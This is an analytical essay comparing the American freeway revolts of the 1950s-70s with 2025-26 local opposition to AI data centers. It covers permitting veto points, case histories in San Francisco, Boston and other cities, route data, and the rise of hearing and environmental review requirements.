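# Local opposition to infrastructure and the course of a technology: freeway revolts, data centers and AI

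## The two building programs and what counts as changing a technology

Local opposition to infrastructure is organized resistance by people who live near a planned road, power plant, pipeline or other large structure. It can stop a single project, and it sometimes changes the law that governs later ones. Two American cases bear on whether it can also change the technology that the structures serve. Between the mid-1950s and the 1970s, residents of at least 50 US cities fought planned urban freeways in what historians call freeway revolts. In 2025 and 2026, residents across the country organized against data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. The results of the freeway revolts are now visible, but the data center campaigns are still going on. Some data center opponents object to AI itself as well as to the building near them.

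The main difference between the two cases is who does the building. Governments planned, paid for and built the freeways. Private companies build most data centers, and governments decide whether to permit them and on what conditions.

### The Interstate program

Many of the contested freeways belonged to the Interstate System, a national network of high-speed highways that drivers can enter and leave only at interchanges. Engineers at the federal Bureau of Public Roads proposed such a network in 1939. In 1944 Congress ordered that 40,000 miles of highway be designated as part of it, but set up no program to pay for them.

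The Federal-Aid Highway Act of 1956, which President Dwight Eisenhower signed on June 29, funded the interstate highways. According to Weingroff's official history, *The Greatest Decade 1956-1966*, the Act raised the plan to 41,000 miles and authorized $25 billion for fiscal years 1957 through 1969. The federal government would pay 90% of the cost and the states 10%. The federal share came from a new Highway Trust Fund, financed by taxes on fuel and other highway products that could be spent only on roads and bridges. Section 108 of the Act, reprinted in the National Archives' *National Interstate and Defense Highways Act (1956)*, declared early completion "essential to the national interest" and set the aim of finishing "as nearly as practicable over a thirteen-year period". That meant finishing in about 1969 or 1970, but construction went on for more than forty years.

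State highway departments chose the exact routes and built the roads, and the Bureau of Public Roads approved the locations. The federal government paid 90% of the cost, which shaped what the states wanted. Brooks and Liscow (2021), in *Infrastructure Costs*, point out that a state's decisions about Interstates were mostly decisions about how to spend federal dollars, and that the law set no overall cap on what a state could spend on an approved route. A 1961 federal estimate put the average urban mile at $3,658,000 and the average rural mile at $639,000. A state's tenth of the urban mile was about $366,000, well below the full cost of the rural mile.

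Officials had drawn most of the map before this money arrived. In August 1947 they designated 37,681 miles, including 2,882 miles of main routes through cities. In September 1955 the bureau added about 2,300 miles of urban loops and spurs, in a booklet called the Yellow Book after the color of its cover. According to *Designating the Urban Interstates* (Weingroff 2017), thirty-eight states and the District of Columbia had requested additions, and many requests included little evidence on traffic or purpose. The bureau accepted practically every belt route the states proposed, and the Defense Department reviewed the result for military value. The finished book contained maps of 123 urban areas and no text explaining the choices.

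Sources differ on how firmly this fixed the routes. Frank Turner, who helped produce the Yellow Book and later ran the Federal Highway Administration, said in a 1988 interview that the maps were only diagrams, "never thought of as being designated routes". The letter sent with the book also allowed for reasonable changes. But Turner added that politicians and local people took the lines for routes that Washington had assigned to them, and fought over them. Brooks and Liscow find that the final routes were typically similar to those planned in the late 1940s and early 1950s. It seems that planners had settled which corridors would get a freeway, while the choice of particular streets stayed open a little longer. By June 1957, a year after the Act, the bureau had approved 80% of the locations in the original 40,000-mile plan. Less than a quarter of the system was to follow existing highways,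 and the rest needed new land.

The 1956 Act gave residents a formal chance to be heard. It required a state to hold a public hearing when a federally aided highway would pass through or bypass a city, town or village, and to consider the economic effects of the location. Highway officials saw the hearings largely as a risk. In March 1957 Alf Johnson, who ran the association of state highway officials, told colleagues that the hearings called for "the finest in public relations". He warned that if a hearing led to a change of route, the political reaction could block the next route too, and said officials should avoid that if possible. Later that year critics of the program asked for a two-year pause on urban Interstates so that cities could draw up land use plans first, an idea the association's president called "a bit ridiculous".

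The Act offered nothing to families who lost their homes. The House had passed a version that let states count relocation payments as a construction cost, so the federal government would have covered 90% of them, but a Senate committee removed the provision. Mohl (2002), in *The Interstates and the Cities*, writes that by the 1960s federal highway construction was demolishing about 37,000 urban homes a year. The people displaced were overwhelmingly poor and Black. This was partly deliberate, because many highway officials and downtown business groups saw freeways as a way to clear neighborhoods they considered slums.

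### AI data centers and the bodies that approve them

A data center houses computer servers and the power and cooling equipment that keeps them running. *The Infrastructure Equation* (Rogers, Ota and colleagues, 2026), a report on Georgia's building boom, lists several common types. Some companies own a data center for private use, others rent space in a shared one, and small "edge" sites sit close to users to cut delays. The largest type, hyperscale, is a warehouse-sized facility for very heavy computing loads, and the AI boom has produced many of them. US spending on data center construction rose from $1.8 billion in 2014 to $28.3 billion in 2024.

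AI companies use these buildings for two kinds of work, training and inference. Training is the long calculation that produces a model. It can occupy thousands of specialized chips at or near full power for days or months. Meta, for example, trained its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Inference is answering users' requests with the finished model, and its power use varies with the time of day and the day of the week. Both require compute, the industry's term for the amount of calculation available to train or run AI models.

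Electricity is usually the hardest thing to supply to a data center. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that single developments are approaching a gigawatt, which is as much power as a city uses. All US data centers together consumed about 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, and a 2024 assessment by Berkeley Lab, a federal research laboratory, projected 325 to 580 terawatt-hours a year by 2028. Even in a state with plenty of generating capacity, a company may be unable to connect a large campus where it wants to, because nearby power lines and transformers are often the limit. Some developers build gas plants on site while they wait for a connection.

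Most designs also need water for cooling. Rogers and colleagues report that a data center in Georgia may need as much as 25% of a local community's supply, and it usually draws on a city system that engineers sized for homes and shops. Designs that recirculate their cooling water use far less. Data centers also need land with suitable zoning, a fast network connection and, very often, a tax break. Thirty-six states have laws authorizing tax incentives for data centers.

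The company that builds a data center may not be the one that uses it. In Saline, Michigan, Related Digital is developing a $16 billion data center for Oracle and OpenAI, as Mural (2026) notes in *Harvard scholar*, an article on how local governments have responded to the data center boom. A township board that objects to AI may therefore have to deal with a property developer rather than an AI company.

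No single authority approves a data center. A city council, county board or township usually controls the zoning. A local utility supplies water and sewer service, and large withdrawals may need a permit from the state environmental agency. An electric utility provides the grid connection, and a state commission reviews the rates that determine how much of the cost falls on other customers. Legislatures and local governments grant the tax terms. Each of these decisions is a veto point, meaning the project needs it and some body can refuse it. These bodies can be obscure. In April 2026 the Ypsilanti Community Utilities Authority, a water authority near Detroit, halted new water and sewer service to data centers for a year. The halt covered a project of the University of Michigan and Los Alamos National Laboratory.

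The most common tool is the moratorium, a temporary ban on accepting or approving new applications, usually while officials write rules. Miklian (2026), in *Data Center Constructions in the United States*, counted 603 moratoria and other local restrictions in 445 counties through October 2026. A state can also take the decision away from its local governments, which is called preemption. West Virginia partly did this in 2025 with a law that reduced local zoning power over data centers.

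Much of the bargaining happens before residents know of it. Miklian describes a sequence of confidential site selection and options on land, then talks about infrastructure and incentives, and only later council votes and permits. A council that hears objections before it grants permits can still decide whether to have the data center at all. Once it has granted them, the developer holds rights under the rules in force on that date, and the argument tends to narrow to the conditions placed on the project. Freeway opponents faced a similar problem, although the Yellow Book, unlike a developer's land options, was public.

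### What follows from who builds

The same governments proposed, paid for and approved the freeways. Opponents were arguing with their own elected officials, or with engineers who answered to those officials, and a legislature could change the whole program by changing the law. The federal government has no comparable construction program for AI data centers. It encourages them, and the Trump administration has named their construction a strategic priority, but the plans and most of the money are private. The public can influence the builders mainly through permits, utility terms and taxes.

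Freeways also had to connect particular places, so a city that refused its segment left a gap in the national network. A company that loses a data center site can look for another with enough power and a network connection, so a refusal may displace the project to another community. Economists who study local government have long treated the threat to build elsewhere as a source of business power, because officials want the investment. Miklian argues that the threat is weaker for data centers, because residents who expect few jobs and don't want the building lose little if the company goes elsewhere.

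Refusing a data center can affect the production of a technology more directly than refusing a freeway did. A city that refused a road did nothing directly to the car factories in Detroit, whereas a data center can be where a company makes its next model. The effect of a refusal depends on how easily the company can find the same compute elsewhere.

### Five outcomes and a test of durability

Opposition can have several different results, though participants on both sides often speak only of winning or losing. Miklian sorts the outcomes of data center disputes by what happens locally: a government adopts a restriction, the restriction covers a particular project, the project takes longer, the developer abandons it, or it goes ahead on changed terms. This scheme is sensible for studying projects, but it leaves out effects on AI as a whole, which a comparison with the car needs. The list below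 keeps the local results and adds two wider ones.

| What opposition changes | In the freeway case | In the data center case |
|---|---|---|
| Location | A route moves, or planners drop it | A project moves to another community, or nobody builds it |
| Terms | The state adds a tunnel or replacement housing | The company pays for grid upgrades or limits its water use |
| Procedure | Later roads need a hearing or a study of harms | Later projects need public notice, a special permit or a vote |
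| Pace | Car use grows more slowly | Companies develop and release more capable AI more slowly |
| Direction | Money and engineering shift toward other kinds of transport or a different kind of car | Companies build different AI systems, or work under different rules |

A change of location can look like a change of pace, but delaying or canceling a project in one county slows AI only if the company ends up with less compute, or gets it later, and can't make up the loss with better methods. Terms and direction are also easy to confuse. A data center that recirculates its cooling water draws less from the local reservoir but runs the same models. Changes of pace and direction come closest to democratic input into AI, meaning the public's influence, directly or through elected bodies, on which AI systems companies build, how fast and under what rules. A change of procedure may or may not lead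 to either, depending largely on whether the body that holds the hearing has the power to consider AI or only noise, water and traffic.

An outcome is durable if, after the campaign has dispersed, it still requires an official or company to act differently than it otherwise would. The same five outcomes and the same test apply to both the freeways and the data centers.

A change must be durable to count, and a temporary pause is not. In March 2026 the city council of Birmingham, Alabama, voted unanimously for a 180-day pause on new applications for hyperscale data centers. The pause expires on its own, although any zoning rules the council writes in the meantime could be durable. A suspended project can also be provisional. Google's planned data center in Luxembourg was stalled for years while the company kept its options there. A durable change need not be permanent, since a legislature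 can repeal almost anything. But repeal requires someone to act, usually in public, whereas a moratorium like Birmingham's ends without any action.

Durability also doesn't measure how much an outcome matters. The 1956 hearing requirement passes the test because it bound every state highway department, whether or not local residents had organized. It is much less clear that the requirement moved many early routes, since highway officials were advising one another on how to get through the hearings with their plans intact.

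## Which freeway campaigns won, and why

The 1956 hearing requirement let residents speak about a road but gave them no power to reject it. To stop a freeway, opponents had to persuade an official or elected body with that power to use it. Then they had to keep the decision in place, often for years, while the state came back with revised plans and warnings about lost federal money. Few campaigns managed both, and some of the most celebrated almost failed near the end.

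### San Francisco

San Francisco revolted early because California started building urban freeways early. Johnson (2008), in *Captain Blake versus the Highwaymen*, traces the conflict to a 1947 state law that raised the gas tax by half and shifted the highway program from ordinary rural roads to freeways running into cities. By 1951 the city's planning commission had approved 25 miles of elevated freeway in a rough grid. The state began with the Embarcadero Freeway, a double-deck road along the downtown waterfront, and turned down every proposal to bury or redesign it.

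The revolt started in the western neighborhoods, far from downtown. In the spring of 1956 William Blake, who chaired the Streets Committee of the Board of Supervisors, the city's elected legislature, held hearings on the Western Freeway, a planned route to the Golden Gate Bridge. In June the board voted 8–3 to cancel it. Mayor George Christopher vetoed the resolution but ordered a new study of the route. In January 1959 the board voted against most of the network, this time unanimously, which ruled out a veto.

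Streetsblog San Francisco's *Revisiting the San Francisco Freeway Revolt* (2009) gives the usual count for that vote, seven of ten routes canceled. Johnson counts five freeways totaling 18.3 miles, about three-quarters of the 1951 plan. The counts seem to differ because the sources divide up connecting roads differently. California Highways, a reference site on the state's routes, lists seven named freeways or parts of freeways in the resolution.

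The board's power came from its control of city streets. Under section 100.2 of California's Streets and Highways Code, the state needs the city's agreement to build a freeway that directly or indirectly closes a city street, unless the closure is temporary and occurs during construction. A freeway through a dense street grid must close many streets or route them over or under it, so the supervisors could hold up the whole project by declining to sign an agreement.

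Johnson disputes the conclusion of several scholars that San Francisco had a veto that other cities lacked. She points out that control over local streets is among the general powers states delegate to cities, and that state legislators argued at length after the 1956 vote about what the California rule meant. In her reading, the vote did much to establish the power. To explain why so few other cities tried the same thing, she argues that San Francisco faced a funded urban freeway program before the 1956 federal Act had fixed urban routes in law and set a deadline for spending the money.

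The city's veto did not settle the matter, because the state could keep asking and had money to offer or withhold. After the 1959 vote, word came from the state capital that the city stood to lose $337 million in federal and state aid, and the mayor promised to restudy the whole plan. A revised plan brought back the Western Freeway, and in July 1961 Blake presented some 30,000 signatures against it and won another unanimous vote. In 1963 the state highway commission threatened to move $100 million to Los Angeles unless the city approved a waterfront route within sixty days. The board refused and endorsed a tunnel instead.

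In October 1964 the board narrowly rejected a freeway along the Panhandle, a strip of parkland, and through a largely Black neighborhood next to it. Terry Francois, the city's first Black supervisor, cast the deciding vote against the wishes of the mayor who had just appointed him. Two weeks later the highway commission approved the route anyway and authorized the state to start buying property along it.

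The last votes came in 1966. Federal officials had set a March 1 deadline for the city and state to agree, with $270 million at stake, and a week before the vote a tally showed a 6–5 majority for each of the two remaining freeways. When Blake announced that he had to leave for Naval Reserve duty in Hawaii, his colleagues postponed the vote for three weeks as a courtesy. In those weeks demonstrations spread, the city's labor council dropped its support for the freeways, and two supervisors changed sides, one on each route. On March 21 the board voted both freeways down, and the city gave up about $200 million in federal aid.

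Johnson concludes that San Francisco came very close to losing. Two votes decided it, ten years after the first hearing.

### Boston

Massachusetts cities evidently couldn't rely on their general powers over streets, because the state legislature had to create a veto for them. The road in dispute was the Inner Belt, a ten-mile, eight-lane, mostly elevated loop through Boston, Somerville, Cambridge and Brookline. The West End Museum's *The Inner Belt* puts 5,000 homes in the road's path, including 1,300 in Cambridge. At a meeting in Cambridge in May 1960, 2,500 residents chanted that they wanted their homes and not a road. A 1961 law let affected communities reject a route, and by October 1962 Cambridge, Somerville and Brookline were all threatening to do so, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Collins Now Says No to Inner* (1962).

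Cambridge's veto held up the Inner Belt, but it also weakened the opposition. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Cambridge and the Inner Belt Highway*, city officials and residents trusted the veto and did little to organize or join forces with neighboring cities. In 1963 the legislature replaced it with arbitration by a panel of one state member, one city member and a neutral chairman, though people still called this the veto. Over the following months the state won tentative approval for its route from the mayor of Boston and then from Somerville, which left Cambridge as the only holdout.

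In 1965 Francis Sargent, the new head of Massachusetts's public works department, set out to remove what remained of the local veto over highways. Federal funding would be available only if the state finished the system by 1972, and highway officials argued that local vetoes would make that impossible. Cotton's *Senate Blocks Highway Veto* reported that ten communities held the veto and that the House wanted to extend it to fourteen. The Senate struck the provision from the bill. Cambridge's main protector in the legislature had just lost his committee chair, and the veto ended that summer.

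Without the veto, opponents had to build a movement. At first most of them assumed the state would build the road and argued only about the route. In 1968 activists from the Inner Belt towns joined those fighting the Southwest Expressway, which threatened another 5,000 homes in Roxbury, a largely Black part of Boston. Their coalition included white liberals, union workers, civil rights organizers and Black Power activists. In 1969 it stopped bargaining over routes and demanded a halt to all highway construction inside Route 128, a ring road about ten miles from downtown. The Leventhal Map & Education Center's *Visualizing Change in Boston Activism Over Time* estimates that more than 2,000 people came to a rally at the State House that January.

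The governor watching from his office was Sargent, who had taken over when John Volpe left to become President Nixon's transportation secretary. Sargent appointed a task force that included opponents of the highways, and early in 1970 it reported that the state would build them "solely because they involve ten cent dollars", a reference to the state's small share of the cost. On February 11 Sargent said on television that officials had been wrong about highways, and he froze construction, land clearing and property taking until a new study was complete.

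Former state transportation secretary James Aloisi describes Sargent's thinking in CommonWealth Beacon's *Sargent's Actions 50 Years Ago Resonate Today*. Alan Altshuler, a political scientist who advised Sargent, remembered the governor calling the decision "the first test" of whether his talk about the environment was genuine. Aloisi adds that Sargent was a savvy politician who could see residents organizing across the region.

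The freeze was temporary, but in December 1971 the study led Sargent to drop the eight-lane plans, and in November 1972 he canceled the Inner Belt and the Southwest Expressway for good. The state gave up 25 miles of highway and later moved the money to public transit. By the summer of 1969, the state had already taken about 300 homes in Cambridge and Somerville and more than 1,200 along the Southwest Expressway route. *The Inner Belt*, by the City of Cambridge, states that bulldozers never destroyed a home in the city, so the worst losses fell elsewhere.

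### Lower Manhattan

New York's Lower Manhattan Expressway would have been a ten-lane elevated road between the Holland Tunnel and two East River bridges. It would have forced out 1,972 families and 804 businesses, according to *This Day In History*, the History channel's online almanac. The writer Jane Jacobs helped lead the opposition. In December 1962 the Board of Estimate, made up of citywide officials and the five borough presidents, unanimously refused to let highway officials condemn the land. A change in the city's charter later undid that refusal.

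Three weeks later a new city charter took effect and let the mayor alone decide whether to acquire property for such a project. The expressway was still in the city's capital budget. In December 1964 the board itself voted to revive the plan, and in June 1965 Mayor Robert Wagner approved the land purchases. Opponents sued, arguing that the 1962 refusal still stood. In *De Salvio v. McMorran* (1965), Justice Arthur Klein of the New York Supreme Court, which is a trial court, dismissed the case because the new charter had given the decision to acquire property to the mayor. He added that the merits of the road were a matter for legislators, not judges.

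Governor Nelson Rockefeller abandoned the plan in 1969, a year after a study raised the issue of carbon monoxide from the traffic. By then the city had rejected the road once and approved it once, and opponents had been fighting it for most of the decade.

### Overtown, Rondo and North Nashville

Highway builders put Interstate 95 through Overtown, the main Black neighborhood of Miami, in the 1960s. An earlier city plan had placed the road along a railroad corridor, but state consultants moved it west into Overtown. One interchange alone displaced about 10,000 people and destroyed much of the business district. No organized campaign delayed the highway for long.

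In St. Paul, local leaders changed the design of Interstate 94 but not its route, which followed Rondo Avenue, the center of the city's Black community. George Herrold, a city planner, had proposed running the highway along rail yards to the north, but highway officials kept the Rondo route. Local leaders, including the minister Floyd Massey, negotiated with the state and got it to build the road below street level instead of elevating it. The state still took the homes of some 600 Black families, and the road opened in 1968.

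In 1967, residents of North Nashville formed a steering committee and sued to stop Interstate 40 from running through the area around Jefferson Street, the city's main Black business street. They argued that the state had chosen the route because of race and had not given proper notice of a public hearing held ten years earlier. The trial judge declined to stop the project. A federal appeals court criticized how officials had handled the hearing notice but also ruled for the state, and the Supreme Court declined to take the case in early 1968. By the time the committee sued, the state was about to award construction contracts.

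### Phoenix and Los Angeles

Planners in Phoenix wanted to carry Interstate 10 through the center of the city on a structure up to 100 feet high, with large spiral interchanges. Eugene Pulliam, publisher of the *Arizona Republic*, campaigned against it in the paper. In 1973 voters rejected the plan by a wide margin. The vote was only advisory, but the city and the state dropped the design. Traffic kept growing, and by 1984 planners had a new version on roughly the same line, with the central section in a tunnel under a park. The road opened in 1990 and was much less damaging than the one voters had rejected.

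Residents of Hawthorne, South Central Los Angeles, Lynwood and Downey fought the Century Freeway, now Interstate 105, for nearly two decades. In 1972 a federal judge stopped work after residents and civil rights and environmental groups sued. The 1979 settlement committed the state to replacement housing and a transit line in the middle of the road. The freeway opened in 1993 and the rail line in 1995. These communities changed the terms of the project but not the route. Norwalk, at the eastern end, kept the freeway out, so the road stops short of its planned connection there.

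### How built routes departed from the 1955 plan

These case histories don't show how often opposition changed a route. *Freeway Revolts!* (Brinkman and Lin, 2019), by two economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, compares the maps in the 1955 Yellow Book with what states built. It uses data from 1950 to 2010 on census tracts, which are areas about the size of a neighborhood, in 64 metropolitan areas. Fifty of those areas had a Yellow Book map, so the evidence on routes covers only their 14,930 tracts. Federal records gave the opening date of each Interstate segment through 1993.

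For each tract they measured the distance to the nearest planned freeway and to the nearest completed one, then calculated the correlation between the two distances within each metropolitan area. A correlation of 1 would mean that states had built the freeways exactly as planned.

| Tracts near freeways that were open by | All tracts | Tracts within 10 miles of the city center |
|---|---|---|
| 1955–1957 | over 0.95 | 0.85 |
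| 1993 | 0.86 | 0.68 |

Freeways matched the plans least near city centers, and the match declined as construction went on. The later figures include the early segments, which mostly followed the plans, so segments that opened in the 1960s and afterward must have strayed further than the 1993 row suggests. Outside cities, states built largely what the plans specified.

Brinkman and Lin argue that hardly anyone in the mid-1950s expected the revolts, and that which segments states built first depended on things like how quickly they could hire staff and whether they already had finished plans. That makes it more plausible that delay itself gave opponents their chance, rather than that builders had left the contested segments for later.

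The routes also shifted toward rivers and old railroad lines. In 1960 a tract near a river or an old railroad line was about 2.5 percentage points more likely to contain an Interstate than a similar tract near neither. By 1970 the difference was about 6 points. Protest and the cost of land probably both contributed, since a 1957 manual for highway engineers already recommended such corridors because the land was easier to acquire.

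Race mattered more as the program went on. Among tracts with similar education, income, density and geography, the 1955 plan and the first few years of construction were no more likely to put a freeway in a Black neighborhood than in a white one. By 1966 an all-Black tract was more than 6 percentage points more likely to have a freeway than an all-white one, which is a considerable gap given that about 26% of all tracts had a freeway by 1993.

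Education shows a similar trend. By 1967 a tract whose share of college graduates was one standard deviation above the local average was 3.7 percentage points less likely to have a freeway. Income and house values predicted little once race and education were taken into account. Brinkman and Lin suggest that educated residents were better able to use the new rules of the 1960s, an idea the economists Edward Glaeser and Giacomo Ponzetto set out in 2018.

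The evidence on race is stronger than the evidence on education. Planners had already tended to avoid better-educated neighborhoods in 1955, so part of the later education gap may reflect the original plan. The race gap was not in the plan, so the plan can't explain it. But this comparison holds education and location constant, and in 1950 residents of Black neighborhoods often had less schooling and lived close to downtowns and railroads. A plan that was neutral by this measure could still route many roads through Black neighborhoods, as it did in Miami and St. Paul.

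Brinkman and Lin had no list of where protests took place, so they inferred the effect of the revolts from when and where routes changed. Their estimates also have wide margins of error.

### Early action, vetoes, allies, money and race

Early protest seems to have helped mainly by causing delay. Mohl, quoted by Brinkman and Lin, found that opposition was weak or absent where builders moved quickly in the late 1950s, and that delay into the 1960s gave neighborhoods time to organize. The Boston veto fits this well. It failed as a legal protection but held up the Inner Belt for several years, and the road was still unbuilt when Sargent became governor.

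Johnson similarly thinks the San Francisco supervisors' best strategy was their willingness to wait. Each year brought more allies, and in the months after the 1966 vote, opponents in New Orleans won a delay for a road whose final design federal officials had already approved. By this measure, North Nashville's residents acted too late, because they organized in 1967, after the state had spent a decade preparing the route.

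Delay could also hurt opponents. The 1972 deadline made each year of waiting more expensive for a state, and officials in California and Massachusetts used the deadline to press for approval.

A legal veto was neither necessary nor sufficient for a campaign to win. San Francisco had one and barely won. Cambridge lost its veto and won later by other means. New York's Board of Estimate rejected the Lower Manhattan Expressway, but a charter change later gave the decision to someone else. In Phoenix, a vote with no legal force was enough to stop a design. It probably mattered who could take the veto away. San Francisco's rested on general state law about streets, while the Massachusetts veto was a provision in a highway funding bill, which the legislature had to revisit whenever it needed to pay for more roads.

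Every clear victory had an elected ally, but this explanation is partly circular, because an elected official usually had to make the final decision. It is more useful to ask why officials changed their positions. Sargent removed the local veto in 1965 but stopped the roads in 1970. In between, opponents from separate towns formed a single coalition, and the environment became a national issue. Blake, by contrast, supported the western neighborhoods from the start, and it's hard to say whether San Francisco would have won without him. His absence in 1966 gave opponents three more weeks to change two votes.

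Federal money explains why so few places refused freeways, but not why some campaigns won and others lost, because the same terms were available everywhere. No state had turned down federal highway money before 1970, according to the West End Museum. Refusing later became less expensive. San Francisco lost its aid in 1966, but after a 1973 law let cities and states redirect Interstate money to transit, New York canceled about as many miles of freeway and gave up little, as Johnson points out. Later campaigners could therefore offer officials transit money in place of the road.

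Race and class clearly affected a campaign's odds (Brinkman and Lin's figures are the best evidence) but did not determine every outcome. The Inner Belt threatened homes in Cambridge that belonged almost entirely to working-class people, and Black organizers in Roxbury led the fight against the Southwest Expressway. In both places residents had help from people with professional skills or political access, including young planners in Cambridge and, eventually, a governor. Rondo's leaders got a meeting with the highway department and a lower road. Residents of North Nashville had a lawsuit but no official who was willing to stop the project.

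Earlier clearances also helped some later campaigns win by preparing residents to resist. By the early 1960s, highway building and urban renewal (the federally funded clearance of neighborhoods that officials considered run-down) were together displacing more than 70,000 families a year. PRRAC's *The Freeway Revolts Then and Now* (2025) traces many anti-highway campaigns to memories of such displacement. In Boston, the city's razing of the West End neighborhood for urban renewal made residents suspicious of the Inner Belt from the first public meetings.

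### How famous victories distort the record

Streetsblog NYC's *The Incomplete Freeway Revolt* (2025), an excerpt from a book on American cities, lists places that freeway opponents saved, including Georgetown in Washington, the French Quarter in New Orleans, the beach at Santa Monica, and Cambridge between Harvard and MIT. Opponents also saved Overton Park in Memphis and the neighborhoods along Portland's canceled Mount Hood Freeway. The excerpt says that the communities they failed to save define the revolt's legacy as much as the places they saved.

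A neighborhood saved from a highway keeps its residents and archives, and people can commemorate the campaign. In 2022 thirteen veterans of the Cambridge campaign held a conference to mark fifty years since their victory. A neighborhood that a highway destroyed has far fewer people left to tell its story, and a place where nobody managed to organize may leave no story at all. Brinkman and Lin add that the press at the time often did not report where and when opposition took place, and may have favored campaigns with famous participants.

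Studying only the freeway campaigns that won distorts estimates of how often campaigns succeeded and explanations of why. A researcher who does this will find determined organizers and a sympathetic official in nearly every case, but won't learn how many losing campaigns had them too. The only national survey ran only from October 1967 to June 1968. The federal Department of Transportation recorded 123 separate disputes in that time, which is enough to show that protest was common but not how often it worked.

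Brinkman and Lin's data avoid part of the problem because they include tracts whether or not anyone there protested. They also suggest something that stories of victory leave out, that a neighborhood's success could push the freeway to a riverbank, a rail line, or a neighborhood with less power to refuse it. This didn't happen everywhere, since San Francisco and Boston ended up with no road on the contested routes.

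## How the revolts helped produce review requirements

Where no official would refuse a freeway, opponents had to rely on what the law required of highway builders, which in 1956 was very little. By 1973 a state that wanted a federally funded urban freeway had to plan it with local governments, hold hearings on both the route and the design, keep it out of parks in most cases and publish a study of its environmental effects. It could also give up the road and keep most of the money. Lawyers use the term "review requirements" for duties to hold hearings, study harms or consider alternatives. The freeway revolts plainly caused some of these requirements, but they probably had only a small part in the broadest one, the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969.

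### The hearing duty and its weakness

The first duty to hold a public hearing predates the Federal-Aid Highway Act of 1958, to which Brinkman and Lin trace it. Section 116(c) of the 1956 Act, reprinted in the Sixth Circuit's *Nashville I-40 Steering Committee v. Ellington* (1968), already contained it. A state could comply by certifying that it had held or offered a hearing and had considered the economic effects. Bypasses worried merchants who depended on passing trade, and a 1950 law had required hearings on them. In 1958 Congress moved the duty into a reorganized highway code and extended it to rural stretches of Interstate. The revolts can't have produced the original duty, because San Francisco's supervisors were only starting their own hearings in the spring of 1956.

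The Bureau of Public Roads could refuse a project that lacked the certificate. Residents could go to court, but the North Nashville case shows how little a court would require of the state. The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Tennessee and three other states, found that officials had announced the 1957 hearing by posting notices with the wrong date in post offices. The transcript omitted many of the audience's questions because the microphones were on the platform. The judges accepted a certificate from a highway department lawyer, who had since died, as evidence that the state had considered the economic effects, and they presumed that officials had done their duty. They agreed that the road would do grave damage, but called highway routing "the prerogative of the executive department of government, not the judiciary".

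The judges did reject Tennessee's argument that the residents had no standing, or right to bring the case. They relied on a 1965 ruling that had let conservationists challenge a power plant on the Hudson River.

### Planning, parks and a second hearing

The Federal-Aid Highway Act of 1962 barred federal officials from approving highway projects in urban areas of more than 50,000 people after July 1, 1965, unless the projects were based on a continuing, comprehensive planning process run jointly by state and local governments. Only the federal government could enforce this, by withholding approval. Brinkman and Lin count the 1962 law among those that helped protesters, but its link to the revolts is weak. Critics had asked for land use plans to come before urban Interstates as early as 1957, when few cities had seen any protest.

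Section 4(f) of the Department of Transportation Act of 1966 went further by forbidding the secretary of the new department to approve a project that took land from a public park, wildlife refuge or historic site unless there was "no feasible and prudent alternative". Even then, the project had to include "all possible planning to minimize harm". The section is directly connected to the revolts. The Federal Highway Administration's compilation *Interstate Withdrawal-Substitution Program* (1998) describes the planned route of Interstate 40 through Overton Park in Memphis as one of the prime examples that led to it. However, the section did nothing for the homes that most freeway opponents were defending.

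Congress repeated the park rule in the Federal-Aid Highway Act of 1968 and broadened what the hearings had to cover. The U.S. Code's *Public hearings* section, as amended that year and in 1970, required states to consider a road's social effects, its impact on the environment and its consistency with the community's planning goals, as well as its economic effects. The same duty was still in the code in 2024, so it passes the test of durability.

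In January 1969 the Federal Highway Administration required two hearings, one before the state settled on a corridor and another before it settled on a design. The rule came months after the federal survey that recorded 123 highway disputes, and the revolts very likely contributed to it. The agency could enforce the rule by withholding approval, and a court could check that the hearings had taken place, but the hearings gave residents no vote on the corridor or the design.

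Congress both helped and opposed the protesters. The 1968 law that widened the hearings also ordered the District of Columbia to build several freeways and a bridge that its residents were fighting.

### The National Environmental Policy Act

President Nixon signed the National Environmental Policy Act on January 1, 1970. It requires every federal agency to write an environmental impact statement before taking a major action that would significantly affect the environment. The statement must describe in detail the action's effects, the harms the agency could not avoid, the alternatives, and any resources the action would permanently use up. State highways fell under the Act because they needed federal money and approval. The Act contains no provision for lawsuits, so opponents sued under the Administrative Procedure Act, a 1946 law that lets courts review federal agencies' decisions.

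In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office that the Act created, set standard steps for meeting the duty. An agency first decided whether the effects were likely to be significant. If it wasn't sure, it wrote a shorter environmental assessment and could stop there if it found no significant effect. If it expected or found significant effects, it announced that it would write a full impact statement and asked other agencies and the public which issues to cover. It then published a draft that compared the proposal with reasonable alternatives, including doing nothing, and gave the public at least 45 days to comment. The agency had to respond to the comments in the final statement and wait at least 30 days before signing a record of decision that explained its choice. Opponents could then sue if they thought the agency had skipped a step or done it inadequately. Congress,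 the courts and the White House have narrowed the process since 2023.

A project in Portland, Oregon, shows what these steps could change. *Urban Decision Making for Transportation Investments* (Edner and Arrington, 1985) follows the planning of the Banfield line, a 15-mile light rail route with a widened freeway beside part of it. The state began its draft in the fall of 1975, when a busway was the favored option. Planners dropped light rail in 1976 as technically unworkable, then restored it in 1977 after the local transit agency, Tri-Met, commissioned its own study. A citizens' committee that grew to more than 120 members got a low-cost option and a full-width freeway added to the list of options. At the public hearing in April 1978, 128 of the 258 individuals who testified favored light rail, and 15 wanted nothing built. The final statement went to Washington in January 1979, and federal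 approval came in 1980.

Edner and Arrington, one of whom worked for Tri-Met, think that choosing the highway department to lead the study partly settled its result, since a wider freeway was a given from the start. When federal transit officials proposed cheaper alternatives, local officials resisted because they had already committed to building something substantial.

The freeway fights seem to have contributed little to the passage of the Act itself. Its main Senate sponsor, Henry Jackson, chaired the Interior Committee, which dealt with public lands, not highways. Two events made the bill urgent in 1969: an oil well blowout off Santa Barbara, California, in January, and a plan for a giant airport beside the Florida Everglades, on which Jackson held hearings in June. His committee's report on the bill did list badly designed transportation among many problems, including water pollution,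 pesticides and radiation.

*Infrastructure Spending* (Brooks and Liscow, 2019) counts how often words beginning with "environ" appeared within 100 words of "interst", the stem of "interstate". The pairing was very rare in the 1950s, rose when the Act passed and stayed high. The count is crude, because the stem also catches phrases like "interstate commerce". Still, if freeway protest had been a main source of the Act, environmental language would probably have entered the highway debate earlier. The timing better fits the view that people debating highways adopted the vocabulary of a wider movement.

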